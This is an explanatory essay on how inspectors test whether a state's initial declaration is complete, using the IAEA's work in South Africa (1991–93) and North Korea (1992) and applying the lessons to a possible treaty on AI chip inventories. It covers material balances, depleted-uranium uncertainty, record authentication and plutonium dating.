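# Verifying that an initial declaration is complete: South Africa, North Korea and AI chip inventories

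## What is an initial declaration, and what does it mean for one to be complete?

An initial declaration is the list of existing material, equipment and sites that a state submits when an arms control agreement takes effect. Starting from this list, inspectors visit the sites, count or weigh what they find there, and track changes from then on. Their counts can show that the listed items exist. It is harder to show that the declaration is complete, meaning that nothing else exists, because counting the listed items cannot rule out others.

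The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, faced this problem in South Africa from 1991 and in North Korea from 1992. Anyone trying to enforce a treaty limiting the computer chips used for advanced AI would face it too, because companies and governments already own large numbers of these chips.

### The agreement and the initial report

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. "Safeguards" is the agency's word for its inspections, measurements and related checks. The agreement applies them to all nuclear material in peaceful use on the state's territory or under its control anywhere else. The model for these agreements is the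 IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972).

Carlson (2020), in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea*, describes narrower agreements with item-specific safeguards, which apply only to the materials and facilities that the agreement names. India, Israel and Pakistan, all outside the NPT, have agreements of this kind. The question of completeness hardly arises under them, because the state has promised nothing about the rest of its programme, whereas a comprehensive agreement covers all of it.

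The IAEA calls its version of the initial declaration the initial report. The report must describe the state's nuclear material as of the last day of the month in which the agreement enters into force, and the state must send it within 30 days of that date. If an agreement takes effect on 5 March, the report gives the stocks of 31 March and is due by 30 April. The agency uses the report to build a single inventory of the state's nuclear material, whatever its origin, and updates that inventory from later reports and its own findings.

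"All nuclear material" does not include uranium in mines or ore-processing plants, where safeguards do not apply, so a report that omits ore can still be complete. A state may also ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material, such as up to a kilogram of plutonium. The IAEA (2022) accordingly uses "undeclared" only for material that the state had a duty to declare and did not.

### Where inspectors could go in 1991

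The standard agreement allows the IAEA to make ad hoc, routine and special inspections. Ad hoc inspections are used partly to check the initial report. With at least a week's notice, inspectors may go to any location where the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present. Routine inspections take over once the agency and the state have agreed detailed arrangements for each facility. In these, inspectors check that reports match records and that the material is in its recorded location, but they may enter only "strategic points", such as storage areas and measuring stations, that both sides have agreed in advance.

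Inspectors' ordinary access therefore depended heavily on what the state reported. If a state left a site out of its report and nothing at the declared sites pointed to it, inspectors had no grounds for an ad hoc or routine visit to it.

Special inspections were meant to fill that gap. The IAEA may request one when it considers the information a state has given, including its explanations, inadequate for the agency to do its job. It must consult the state at once, and inspectors get the additional access only if the state agrees. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to arbitration or to the agency's Board of Governors, a body of member states. If the Board finds the matter essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without delay.

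The agency has hardly ever used this right. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, counts only two uses in about fifty years, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and thinks the IAEA has lost the power by not using it. Kelley, who took part in the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, attributes the agency's reluctance to the crisis that demanding a special inspection of a sovereign state could cause. By that count, the agency had no experience of special inspections when South Africa's agreement took effect in 1991.

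### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a state declares four drums of enriched uranium in a warehouse, each holding 50 kg. Inspectors find the four drums and weigh them, confirming 50 kg in each. The declaration is correct because what the state declared exists, in the amounts stated. Now suppose a fifth drum sits in a railway tunnel 200 km away. The declaration is still correct about the warehouse, but it is incomplete, and more careful weighing in the warehouse would never reveal the fifth drum.

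The expression "correctness and completeness" came out of a discussion among IAEA officials. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, held in Vienna in December 2009, includes one account of it. A participant named Laura recalled working out the expression in the offices of Hans Blix, then the agency's director general. The group debated at length whether correctness already implied completeness. Arguably it does, since a report on "all" nuclear material that omits some of it is wrong in the ordinary sense. They decided to keep the ideas separate. Correctness would mean, in her words, that "if they said they had it, then they did", and completeness would include the absence of undeclared material and activities.

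She gave no date for the meeting. The phrase was in official use by September 1991, when the IAEA's member states asked Blix to verify the "correctness and completeness" of South Africa's inventory, according to Rockwood in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. Dimitri Perricos, an inspector who also spoke to PNNL, recalled that inspectors began to focus on completeness because of Iraq and North Korea, then applied that lesson in South Africa. That order cannot be quite right, because North Korea's agreement dates from 1992. Iraq fits better, because the discovery of its undeclared weapons programme in 1991 had just shown what inspectors could miss by looking only at declared sites.

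Some member states were still disputing two decades later whether the IAEA was entitled to ask about completeness. For the first twenty years of comprehensive agreements, inspectors worked facility by facility and did not try to establish that a state had no undeclared material elsewhere. Rockwood, who worked in the agency's legal office from 1985 to 2013, argues that this was a habit the law did not require. The agreements give the agency both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material, and the drafters had considered and rejected a proposal to confine inspection to whatever the state reported. She is defending the agency's authority, but the drafting history strongly supports her. The Board's decisions do too. The IAEA told its 1995 General Conference that a series of them, beginning in 1992, had reaffirmed that safeguards must give assurance that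 declarations are both correct and complete.

A subtler objection is that the agency may follow up signs of undeclared material but may not go looking for them. Blix answered this with a story, which Rockwood repeats, about a person who searches for a lost key under a street lamp, rather than where it fell, because it is easier to look where there is light.

The critics were right that inspectors cannot prove a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. Blix conceded to the Board that no system of safeguards, however extensive, could give absolute assurance of this. The IAEA still describes its aim as "credible" assurance. In practice, inspectors look for the signs that undeclared material would probably leave and, if they find none after a serious search, report that with some degree of confidence. How much confidence they can justify depends on what they were able to examine.

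### The materials, and how much of them matters

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is U-238. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with more U-235 and a leftover stream with less, called depleted uranium. Uranium enriched to below 20 per cent U-235 is low enriched uranium, the usual fuel of power reactors. At 20 per cent or more it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), which a state can use in a bomb without enriching it further.

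Plutonium barely occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when U-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the used fuel, mixed with uranium and intensely radioactive waste products. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium and uranium from that waste, and one continuous run of it is called a reprocessing campaign.

The IAEA judges how much a discrepancy matters using the significant quantity, its rough measure of the material needed for one bomb. A significant quantity is 25 kg of U-235 in HEU, or 8 kg of plutonium. These figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they differ from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. A stock of 100 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent contains 90 kg of U-235, or 3.6 significant quantities.

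The form of the material matters too. The IAEA estimates that a state that already has tested manufacturing processes and all the necessary facilities could turn plutonium or HEU metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. It would need one to three months if the plutonium or HEU were still in used fuel, and three to twelve months if it started with low enriched uranium. So an undeclared stock of HEU metal is a much more urgent problem than an equal weight of low enriched uranium.

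### The material balance

Nuclear inspectors check quantities with a material balance, which works like the reconciliation of a bank account. They take the opening stock of a plant, add everything that came in or that the plant produced, subtract everything that went out, and compare the result with the closing stock that they can measure. The difference is material unaccounted for (MUF). With invented figures for plutonium at a reprocessing plant over one year:

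- Expected closing stock: 40 kg at the start + 100 kg separated − 90 kg shipped = 50 kg
- Measured closing stock: 49 kg
- MUF: 50 kg − 49 kg = 1 kg

A kilogram can go missing without theft or diversion. Liquids and powders stick to pipes and filters, and every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent in the material balance of a plutonium reprocessing plant, and about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant. One per cent of the 100 kg that passed through this plant is 1 kg, so measurement error alone could account for the gap. At a plant that handled 800 kg a year, 1 per cent would be 8 kg, which is one significant quantity of plutonium. MUF can also be negative, when inspectors measure more material than is recorded in the books.

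Where a facility instead holds nuclear material as separate, identifiable objects, such as whole fuel assemblies that nobody opens, staff count them, and material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero. Any other figure points to a problem that somebody has to trace, perhaps only a bookkeeping mistake.

### AI chips and the unit for counting them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as the H100, which the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Training a large model takes many chips, so operators network them into a cluster that can work on one task. Because chips differ widely in speed, a count alone is a poor measure of what their owner can do. Analysts therefore convert counts into H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100. For example, 10,000 H100s and 5,000 chips that are twice as fast add up to 20,000 H100-equivalents.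 The conversion is approximate, because the relative speed of two chips depends on the kind of calculation and on how fast they can move data. An initial declaration under a chip treaty would presumably list both the physical chips and their capacity.

### Why an omission at the start is different

A stock that a state leaves out of its initial declaration is an evasion reserve, which the state can use to break the agreement from the first day. The state obtains this stock differently from any it gets by cheating later.

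A state that decides to cheat some years into an agreement has to act while inspectors are watching. If it takes plutonium from a declared store, the closing stock falls and the loss may show up as material unaccounted for (MUF). Secret production requires raw material, a working plant and people to run it, and a secret purchase involves a seller and a shipment. Any of these may give the state away. An evasion reserve requires no new production or purchase, because the state acquired the material before the agreement took effect, in some cases without breaking any rule. Afterwards it only has to keep quiet and keep the hiding place secure.

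The material balance will not expose the reserve later either. Suppose the state that owns the plant in the example above also has 30 kg of plutonium in an undeclared bunker. Its true opening stock is 70 kg and its true closing stock is 79 kg, but the extra 30 kg is in both figures and cancels out. MUF is still 1 kg, and the hidden plutonium will not affect it in any year that the bunker stays shut. Likewise, if a state left a warehouse of chips off its list, monitoring every declared cluster without error would not help inspectors find it.

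The opening figure is the weak point because the inspectors took it from the state. To test it, they have to start the balance on the day the plant first ran, when it had no stock of product, and reconstruct what it has made since. The IAEA took on this task at South Africa's enrichment plants.

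## How did the IAEA test South Africa's 1991 declaration?

South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, after more than fifteen years of enriching uranium without IAEA inspection. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. On 30 October the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state company that ran the nuclear programme, sent the IAEA an initial report listing the country's stocks of nuclear material as of 30 September. Inspectors arrived in November.

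Four days after the agreement took effect, the IAEA's General Conference of member states passed a resolution calling for the agency also to check that the inventory was complete, according to *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica* by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos. Many people had long suspected that South Africa had a nuclear weapons programme, and Perricos told PNNL that the inspectors felt a particular responsibility to the African states, which were vocal at the conference. Blix appointed a team of senior safeguards staff. The IAEA published their findings in *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) and *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

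The team concentrated on two enrichment plants next to the Pelindaba nuclear centre near Pretoria, and on the workshops that turned the enriched uranium into metal and fuel. It left out the country's reactors, which the agency had inspected since their construction under older, item-specific agreements. The Pilot Enrichment Plant had made all of South Africa's HEU, while the larger Semi-Commercial Enrichment Plant made low enriched uranium for the Koeberg power station near Cape Town. South Africa had declared several hundred kilograms of HEU, and the team had to find out whether the pilot plant had made more.

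The plant's uneven operating history complicated the IAEA's work. Stumpf, who headed the AEC, gives the main dates (Stumpf 1995). The first stages started up at the end of 1974, the whole plant ran from March 1977, and it produced its first HEU in January 1978. In August 1979 the uranium hexafluoride gas that the plant enriched reacted with its hydrogen carrier gas, forcing a shutdown. The plant restarted in April 1980 but did not produce HEU again until July 1981. For part of 1986 it made low enriched uranium instead, and it closed in February 1990.

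### Fifteen years of records

The AEC first offered the operating records of the pilot plant. The team considered these insufficient, and the AEC agreed to add the plant's accounts, its electricity consumption, the records of the semi-commercial plant, a history of all movements of nuclear material including imports, and its own yearly figures for material unaccounted for (MUF). Safeguards agreements require a state to keep such records for only five years, but the AEC had kept many of them since the mid-1970s. Perricos thought the team could not have judged completeness without them.

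The records had too many pages to check one by one, so the team made random checks of their overall consistency and then examined in detail the periods when production had risen or fallen. A colleague whom the PNNL conversations identify only as Rich recalled reconstructing fifteen years of operations with hand calculators. The inspectors compared records that different people had kept for different purposes: uranium entering and leaving, transfers between buildings, the number of enrichment stages running, and electricity use. If the plant had made more HEU than South Africa declared, it would have used more electricity or run while the logs recorded it as shut, and the records should have conflicted. The IAEA reported that they agreed with one another and with the declared production.

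The electricity data began only in 1980, so they did not cover the first nineteen months or so of HEU production, from January 1978 to August 1979, when the plant made the material for South Africa's first bomb. For that period the team had to rely on the other records.

Forged records can be consistent with each other, so the agency tested the records' authenticity, which Perricos said it had never done before. The South Africans would not let the records leave the country, but they allowed inspectors to take some samples. Laboratories in several countries, including the US Federal Bureau of Investigation's, dated the paper and ink, and all found that the dates were right. Rich told PNNL that he had not doubted the records, because he had read them for long enough to recognise individual operators' habits, which he did not think anyone could fake.

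The dating rules out records invented in 1991 for the inspectors, but it cannot show that the operators recorded the truth in 1982. They had little reason to falsify the records, though. Managers needed accurate figures to run the plant, and the operators did not expect inspections because, according to Stumpf, the government of the time was not seriously thinking of joining the NPT.

### The U-235 balance

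The team also used the records to draw up a material balance for U-235 alone. An enrichment plant does not create or destroy U-235, so whatever goes in with the natural uranium must come out in the enriched product or the depleted uranium, apart from losses and what stays in the pipes. If the declared stocks contain less U-235 than went in, the remainder could be in undeclared HEU.

The team found an "apparent discrepancy" in this balance at both plants, but the IAEA did not publish its size. The IAEA suggested that errors in the accounts might be the cause, because the AEC had measured its enriched uranium by the standards of the time but had no formal programme for measuring depleted uranium, which the plant's managers considered nearly worthless. The managers had also been unwilling to interrupt production to drain equipment, and they lacked instruments for measuring the material held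 inside it. The 1979 accident, in which the plant lost a large amount of gas, probably made the accounts less certain still. The team considered the AEC's own MUF figures so uncertain that it left them out of the calculation.

Depleted uranium matters so much here because of its quantity. An enrichment plant takes in a great deal of natural uranium to make a little HEU, and nearly all the mass ends up as depleted uranium. Only a small proportion of that is U-235, but the total is large. Stumpf wrote that the AEC's more than 270 cylinders of depleted uranium held far more U-235 than all the HEU did.

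An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows the effect of a small measuring error:

- Depleted uranium in store: 300 tonnes, or 300,000 kg
- Uncertainty in its U-235 content: 0.02 percentage points
- U-235 that this uncertainty can hide: 300,000 kg × 0.0002 = 60 kg
- In significant quantities: 60 kg ÷ 25 kg = 2.4

If the recorded U-235 content of the tails is 0.45 per cent but the true figure is 0.43 per cent, then 60 kg more U-235 left the plant in enriched product than the records show. Weighing the declared HEU again would not reveal this, because the error is in the figure for the tails.

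South Africa's real figures were considerably worse. Cochran (1994), of the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, compiled the AEC's disclosures in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*. The pilot plant had left about 370 tonnes of depleted uranium with an average U-235 content of 0.456 ± 0.071 per cent (one standard deviation). The content had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent over the years, and operators had filled the cylinders in layers, so a sample from one part of a cylinder could differ from the rest.

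A kilogram of the natural uranium contained 7.11 grams of U-235, and a kilogram of the depleted uranium contained 4.56 grams. For each kilogram of depleted uranium, about 2.55 grams of U-235 had therefore gone into enriched product. Over 370 tonnes, this comes to about 945 kg. An error of 0.71 grams per kilogram changes that total by about 263 kg, and the usual 95 per cent margin is twice that. The AEC gave the margin as 526 kg of U-235, or 21 significant quantities. The balance alone could not have excluded a hidden stock large enough for several bombs.

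The AEC replied that the actual discrepancy was less than a fifth of this margin. Cochran inferred that between 88 and 105 kg of U-235 was missing from the declared HEU. The upper figure follows from the AEC's statement, but the lower one is a guess that assumes the AEC would have said "a sixth" if it could. Cochran acknowledges that the true figure might be smaller. A discrepancy of 88 kg would be three and a half significant quantities.

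The AEC said the missing U-235 was in the depleted uranium. Cochran objected that better measurements could just as easily raise the discrepancy as lower it, and that only South Africa knew whether it had hidden some HEU. He was right about the statistics of the depleted uranium, but his argument didn't address the operating records, which he could not examine. His figures for the discrepancy also came from a talk Stumpf gave in July 1993, before the IAEA reported that it had narrowed the gap.

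### How much could the plant have made?

The team then asked whether the plant was physically capable of making more HEU than South Africa had declared, a question that did not depend on measuring depleted uranium.

On paper, the pilot enrichment plant could have performed much better than the AEC said it had. Engineers measure an enrichment plant's output in separative work units, which express the effort of separating isotopes. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, put the plant's original design capacity at 10,000 to 15,000 units a year and its potential after improvements at 20,000. It assumed an actual average of about 10,000, enough for some 60 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year if the plant made nothing else. By Cochran's count, the plant spent 115.5 months producing HEU. Had it run at its full potential throughout, it could have made nearly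 580 kg more than at the assumed average, or about ten bombs of the South African design at 55 kg each. This is an upper limit, because the improvements came gradually, but it indicates how much any estimate of South Africa's HEU depended on whether the plant had performed as badly as the AEC said.

The team went through many thousands of records of operations and shutdowns to settle this. The AEC also supplied technical reports from the plant's working life, which described how chemical losses peculiar to its gas mixture and construction materials had held down output. In 1993 the IAEA called it "reasonable to conclude" that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the initial report. The wording is cautious, but the finding is stronger than the material balance alone could have supported, because the engineers had written about the losses as a production problem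 years before any inspector asked about them.

Inspectors also traced the HEU after it left the plant. They audited the workshops that made metal and reactor fuel and found that the HEU in the initial report was consistent with the recorded transfers.

The inspectors had weaker evidence about imports. In 1981 South Africa had bought low enriched uranium that was not under safeguards. If it had fed this material into the pilot plant in place of natural uranium, it could have produced much more HEU with the same amount of enrichment work, because much of that work goes into the first few per cent. The AEC said that it had used the material for Koeberg fuel. The records supported this, and the team's analysis of samples found no sign of imported low enriched uranium in the feed. But the AEC would not name the suppliers of its unsafeguarded uranium and therefore withheld the shipping documents,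 so the inspectors had only South Africa's own account of how much it had imported.

### Waste drums and access

Some of the uranium was in thousands of drums of filters and other contaminated waste on a hill at Pelindaba. The team needed at least a rough estimate of the drums' contents to close the uranium balance. Perricos told PNNL that choosing drums properly at random was difficult because it might mean reaching the last drum in the last row, and that there were cobras and pythons among the drums. Inspectors did what they could, and work on the drums continued for many years.

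The inspectors also visited places that were not in the initial report. They did not need to request a special inspection because the government had offered them access. Perricos remembered a letter promising access "anytime, anyplace to anyone", while Stumpf's version of the offer ends with "within reason". In 1993 the IAEA described a slightly narrower offer than Perricos remembered, with a standing invitation to any site connected with the former weapons programme and case-by-case requests for access to other sites. According to Kelley, the two sides had also agreed to exclude foreign suppliers and the military systems for delivering the bombs from the later weapons investigation. South Africa had been under sanctions during the programme, and disclosing its suppliers could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in the country.

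Within those limits, South Africa seems to have kept its word. The team reported in both years that it had seen every location it asked to see. Stumpf considered this kind of openness more useful than the special inspection procedure, which he thought easily became confrontational. Such openness depends on a government that wants inspectors to succeed.

Inspectors sampled buildings and soil at several sites, but the technique was new and, in Kelley's judgement, played almost no part in the outcome. They once unexpectedly found HEU at a firing site and traced it to a workshop that had handled both HEU and natural uranium, where one had contaminated the other.

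### What the 1992 report did not mention

In September 1992 the team reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's inventory of nuclear material or list of facilities was incomplete. The IAEA mentioned nuclear weapons only to say that it had found no sign of testing at one desert site. On 24 March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told Parliament that South Africa had built nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT. South Africa had completed six bombs and made the HEU core and some other parts of a seventh.

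After that speech, several passages of the 1992 report took on a new meaning. At Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, the team had seen a corrugated metal building about twenty metres wide with a large concrete ramp on its floor. Its hosts said the air force used the building for storage and as a workshop. The team found no evidence of nuclear explosive tests there, and none had taken place. But in the 1970s South Africa had dug two deep shafts at the site for nuclear tests. According to Stumpf, technicians returned in 1987 to inspect the shafts and put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them. This shed is very likely the building the inspectors saw.

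Building 5000 at Pelindaba is a similar case. The AEC accurately described it as a disused critical facility, a place where staff bring nuclear material just to the point of a chain reaction. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that the IAEA had learned of the building from Western intelligence, and that South African scientists had used it in the late 1970s to check that the HEU for their first bomb would behave as they had calculated. The AEC also told the team about an abandoned plan for a research reactor near Mossel Bay, on the south coast. The team did not go there because construction had never started. The IAEA explained in 1993 that the weapons programme had intended this reactor as a possible source of plutonium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase a bomb's power.

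None of this made the initial report incomplete. South Africa had to declare the nuclear material and facilities it had when the agreement took effect on 16 September 1991. By 6 September it had removed the HEU from its bombs, melted it down and returned the last of it to the AEC, and the initial report included that material. Stumpf argued that neither the treaty nor the General Conference's request obliged South Africa to describe a programme it had already ended, and Kelley agrees that it had no duty to state where the HEU came from or what it was for. South Africa did withhold the history of its material. Concealing that history is a reason for distrust, but it does not give a state an evasion reserve.

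Inspectors had already guessed much of what de Klerk disclosed in his speech. Perricos told PNNL that nobody would make so much HEU just to fuel Safari, South Africa's only research reactor, and that without the speech the agency would have had to say so itself. Estimates in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (Albright, 2015) support his reasoning, as they put the reactor's use of South African uranium between 1981 and 1994 at about 75 kg, enriched to 45 per cent. The weapons programme had received about 478 kg, most of it enriched to around 90 per cent. A large part of the declared stock was weapon-grade metal. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that inspectors suspected a weapons programme soon after they arrived but kept this to themselves, as the agency's confidentiality rules required.

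Stumpf said the South African government feared that admitting its past earlier would bring confrontational inspections like those in Iraq, and that internal political conflict also made an admission difficult. Other states may likewise have a motive to hide their past even when they intend to declare all of their material.

### How the HEU discrepancy narrowed

The team made four more visits between the two reports. It reviewed particular periods of operation and shutdown with AEC officials and obtained explanations that, according to the IAEA, substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The agency again gave no figures. It concluded that, allowing for the normal uncertainties in old records, the amount of U-235 in the plant's products was consistent with the amount fed in.

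De Klerk's speech gave the inspectors a second set of accounts for checking the HEU. Armscor, the state arms company, had built all but the first of the bombs and had kept its own record of the HEU it received from the AEC and returned. Inspectors compared the two sets and concluded that Armscor had returned all of the HEU before the agreement took effect. They also checked the log books for each bomb against the identification numbers on the surviving parts. The amount of HEU, the number of bombs and the facilities they visited were all consistent with the programme South Africa now described.

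The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* gives a different explanation, that the figures came to agree because the agency added previously unreported HEU from the weapons programme. This is difficult to reconcile with the IAEA's audit, which placed that HEU under safeguards from the first day. South Africa had reported the material in 1991 but not what it had been used for.

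Several matters were still unresolved in September 1993. The discrepancy at the semi-commercial plant remained because the team had given it a lower priority, sensibly, since that plant was designed to make only low enriched uranium. There were also no records of the natural and depleted uranium that had gone into the weapons programme. The AEC and Armscor explained that they had regarded these as ordinary metals. The IAEA saw no indication that substantial amounts were missing, but it could not draw up a balance without records of the transfers.

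Many of the weapons documents no longer existed. De Klerk had ordered their destruction on 17 March 1993, and staff finished the work on 23 March, the day before the speech. Records of the HEU in the dismantled bombs survived, but nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first bomb's other components or of the experimental models. The inspectors later wanted the remaining papers destroyed so that nobody could use them to build a bomb. Perricos described following trucks into the desert and burning the records they carried. Kelley concludes that a state should not destroy evidence before inspectors have analysed it thoroughly. In South Africa, the loss affected the weapons history more than the HEU count, which rested mainly on the enrichment plant's records.

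### Outside estimates and doubts

South Africa never published its HEU inventory, arguing that disclosure would be unwise because it kept all the material in one place. The IAEA's rules prevented the agency from publishing the figure on its own, so outsiders had to estimate it.

Cochran worked backwards from the depleted uranium. He subtracted the part that came from starting up the plant and making reactor fuel, and calculated that the rest corresponded to 843 kg of HEU enriched to 90 per cent. After deducting the supposed discrepancy, he estimated that South Africa had reported 735 kg, give or take 53 kg. That margin includes a guess about how long the plant took to start up, but it is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the depleted uranium, which Cochran put at 526 kg of U-235 elsewhere in the paper.

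Albright later published a breakdown of the plant's entire output, with uses as of September 1991:

| Use | HEU (kg) | U-235 in it (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 478 | 418 |
| Fuel for the Safari reactor | 213 | 98 |
| Blending into power reactor fuel | 169 | 111 |
| Small test reactor | 5 | 2 |
| Unassigned, other uses and losses | 128 | 48 |
| Total | 993 | 677 |

The two estimates are closer than they look. Cochran expressed his as uranium enriched to 90 per cent, but much of the actual output was only about 45 per cent U-235. His 735 kg contains 662 kg of U-235, against Albright's 677 kg, although Albright also counts material that the AEC had already blended into reactor fuel. Estimates of the weapons material changed more. The Institute for Science and International Security had earlier estimated that the plant produced about 400 kg of uranium enriched above 80 per cent in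 total. Albright, writing for the same institute, later assigned 478 kg to the weapons programme alone, so even well-informed analysts without access to the records could be wrong by more than the amount needed for a bomb.

Albright's figures also suggest that the original accounts fell somewhat short. South Africa stated in 1991 that the plant had produced and used about 921 kg of HEU. Staff recovered, identified or measured the other 70 kg or so after the plant had closed. Some of it was in scrap, powders and filters, and some came from recalculating earlier figures. Most of this material seems to belong to a category for which Albright gives an average enrichment of 42 per cent. At that level, 70 kg contains about 30 kg of U-235, slightly more than one significant quantity. So a state that was apparently trying to declare everything may still have missed about that much, in forms that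 would have been awkward to use. An inspector who later finds undeclared material therefore cannot assume that somebody hid it.

In late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), then the main opposition to the white minority government, charged that the government might have hidden weapon-grade uranium from the IAEA, and it remained suspicious after de Klerk's speech. When the ANC came to power in 1994, it had both the means to look for a hidden stock and a strong political reason to expose one, but no such stock has publicly come to light. This is only indirect evidence that none was hidden, but it does not depend on the AEC's records or on the inspectors' reading of them.

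### The conclusion for 2010

The IAEA did not consider the case fully closed in 1993. Its strongest finding about a state, called the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities, with no diversion of declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities. According to the Belfer Center, South Africa first received this finding in the agency's statement for 2010. In *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*, South Africa's governor on the IAEA Board counted nearly 18 years from the end of the weapons programme to the finding, and used the delay to urge patience with the agency's work in Iran.

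The 18-year delay had reasons other than suspicion of a hidden bomb. The IAEA draws the broader conclusion only for states that have also accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access, and South Africa did not do so until 2002. Much of the remaining work concerned waste. Inspectors and AEC staff spent years measuring small amounts of HEU in the drums at Pelindaba, which slightly increased the declared stock. Kelley describes this as an accounting problem that gave no cause to fear a revival of the weapons programme. Some of the HEU waste took until 2012 to characterise.

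A new team could not easily repeat the investigation. Kelley reports that the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day work in South Africa in the late 1990s. When some of them turned up in 2008, the agency shredded them.

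## How did inspectors discover that North Korea's 1992 declaration did not fit the evidence?

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985, but its comprehensive safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late. The country sent the IAEA an initial report on 4 May, and inspectors began checking it that month. In July they started to get results that did not fit what North Korea had told them.

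North Korea gave the inspectors few operating records, so they could not test the declaration as the South African team had. They had to work mainly from the plutonium itself, the waste from its production and the specks left on surfaces inside the plant.

### What North Korea declared

When IAEA officials went to North Korea in 1991 to prepare for inspections, they officially knew of very little there beyond the IRT, a research reactor the Soviet Union had supplied. According to Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*, North Korean officials came to the chief inspector's room late one night, took him out and told him that there were several more facilities.

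*The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) lists what North Korea added in its initial report: a fuel factory, a working reactor, two much larger reactors under construction and a "radiochemical laboratory". Analysts call the working reactor the 5 MWe reactor because its electrical output was 5 megawatts, although it produced about 25 megawatts of heat. It stands at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 km north of Pyongyang, and had run on natural uranium since 1986. Britain had used reactors of this type in the 1950s to make plutonium for its first warheads.

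The Radiochemical Laboratory, also at Yongbyon, was a reprocessing plant 180 metres long and six storeys high. Blix toured it in May 1992 and judged the building about 80 per cent complete, with about 40 per cent of the equipment in place. North Korean officials told him that they had run only one reprocessing campaign there, in the spring of 1990, on a few damaged fuel rods from the 5 MWe reactor. Before that, they said, their scientists had separated only a few grams of plutonium, from IRT fuel in 1975, and had then built an industrial plant without first building a pilot plant. Western officials thought this possible, but some suspected that an undiscovered pilot plant existed.

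Published accounts of the declared quantity differ. Albright (1994) writes in *North Korean Plutonium Production* that North Korea declared that the damaged rods held about 130 grams of plutonium, and that it recovered about 90 grams and lost the rest in waste and equipment. Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, gives 62 grams recovered out of about 90 grams in 86 broken rods. In both versions, the plant recovered about 69 per cent of the plutonium. Albright considered the loss high but possible for a plant that was just starting up. Even 90 grams is only about 1 per cent of a significant quantity.

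North Korea had thus admitted to owning a plant that could supply a weapons programme. The dispute was over how much it had already used the plant.

### The samples

At the Radiochemical Laboratory, inspectors sampled the declared plutonium, material caught in the processing equipment and several kinds of waste. The operators were willing to help sample the waste but had no proper means of doing so. They improvised a way to reach the most radioactive liquid, and North Korean officials later told the IAEA that some operators had received excessive doses of radiation.

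Inspectors also wiped surfaces in and around the plant's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Workers used these boxes at the end of the process to turn purified liquid plutonium into a solid oxide. Laboratories can analyse a swipe that picks up only a few femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of plutonium, so cleaning a glove box until it looks spotless does not remove the evidence.

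The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analysed the samples together with affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States. The agency had only recently begun to use the swipe technique, which specialists had developed for the inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Albright thinks that the technique surprised the North Koreans and that older inspection methods might have missed the discrepancies.

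### Dating the plutonium

Plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes. In fuel from the 5 MWe reactor, nearly all of it is plutonium-239, a few per cent is plutonium-240, and less than half a per cent is plutonium-241. Plutonium-241 decays into a different element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14 years.

Reprocessing removes americium along with other waste products, so freshly purified plutonium contains almost none. Americium then builds up again at a known rate, so inspectors can calculate the time since separation from the ratio of americium to plutonium-241.

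N is the number of plutonium-241 atoms at separation, and t is the number of years since then. The decay constant λ is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the half-life of 14 years, or 0.693 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.0495 per year.

- Plutonium-241 remaining: N × e^(−λt)
- Americium-241 formed: N × (1 − e^(−λt))
- Ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241: (1 − e^(−λt)) ÷ e^(−λt) = e^(λt) − 1

N cancels out, so the size of the sample doesn't matter. The formula ignores the decay of the americium itself, which is negligible here because its half-life is more than 400 years. For samples that a laboratory analyses in the middle of 1992, it gives:

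| Years since separation | Americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 | Date of separation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | mid-1991 |
| 2 | 0.10 | mid-1990 |
| 3 | 0.16 | mid-1989 |

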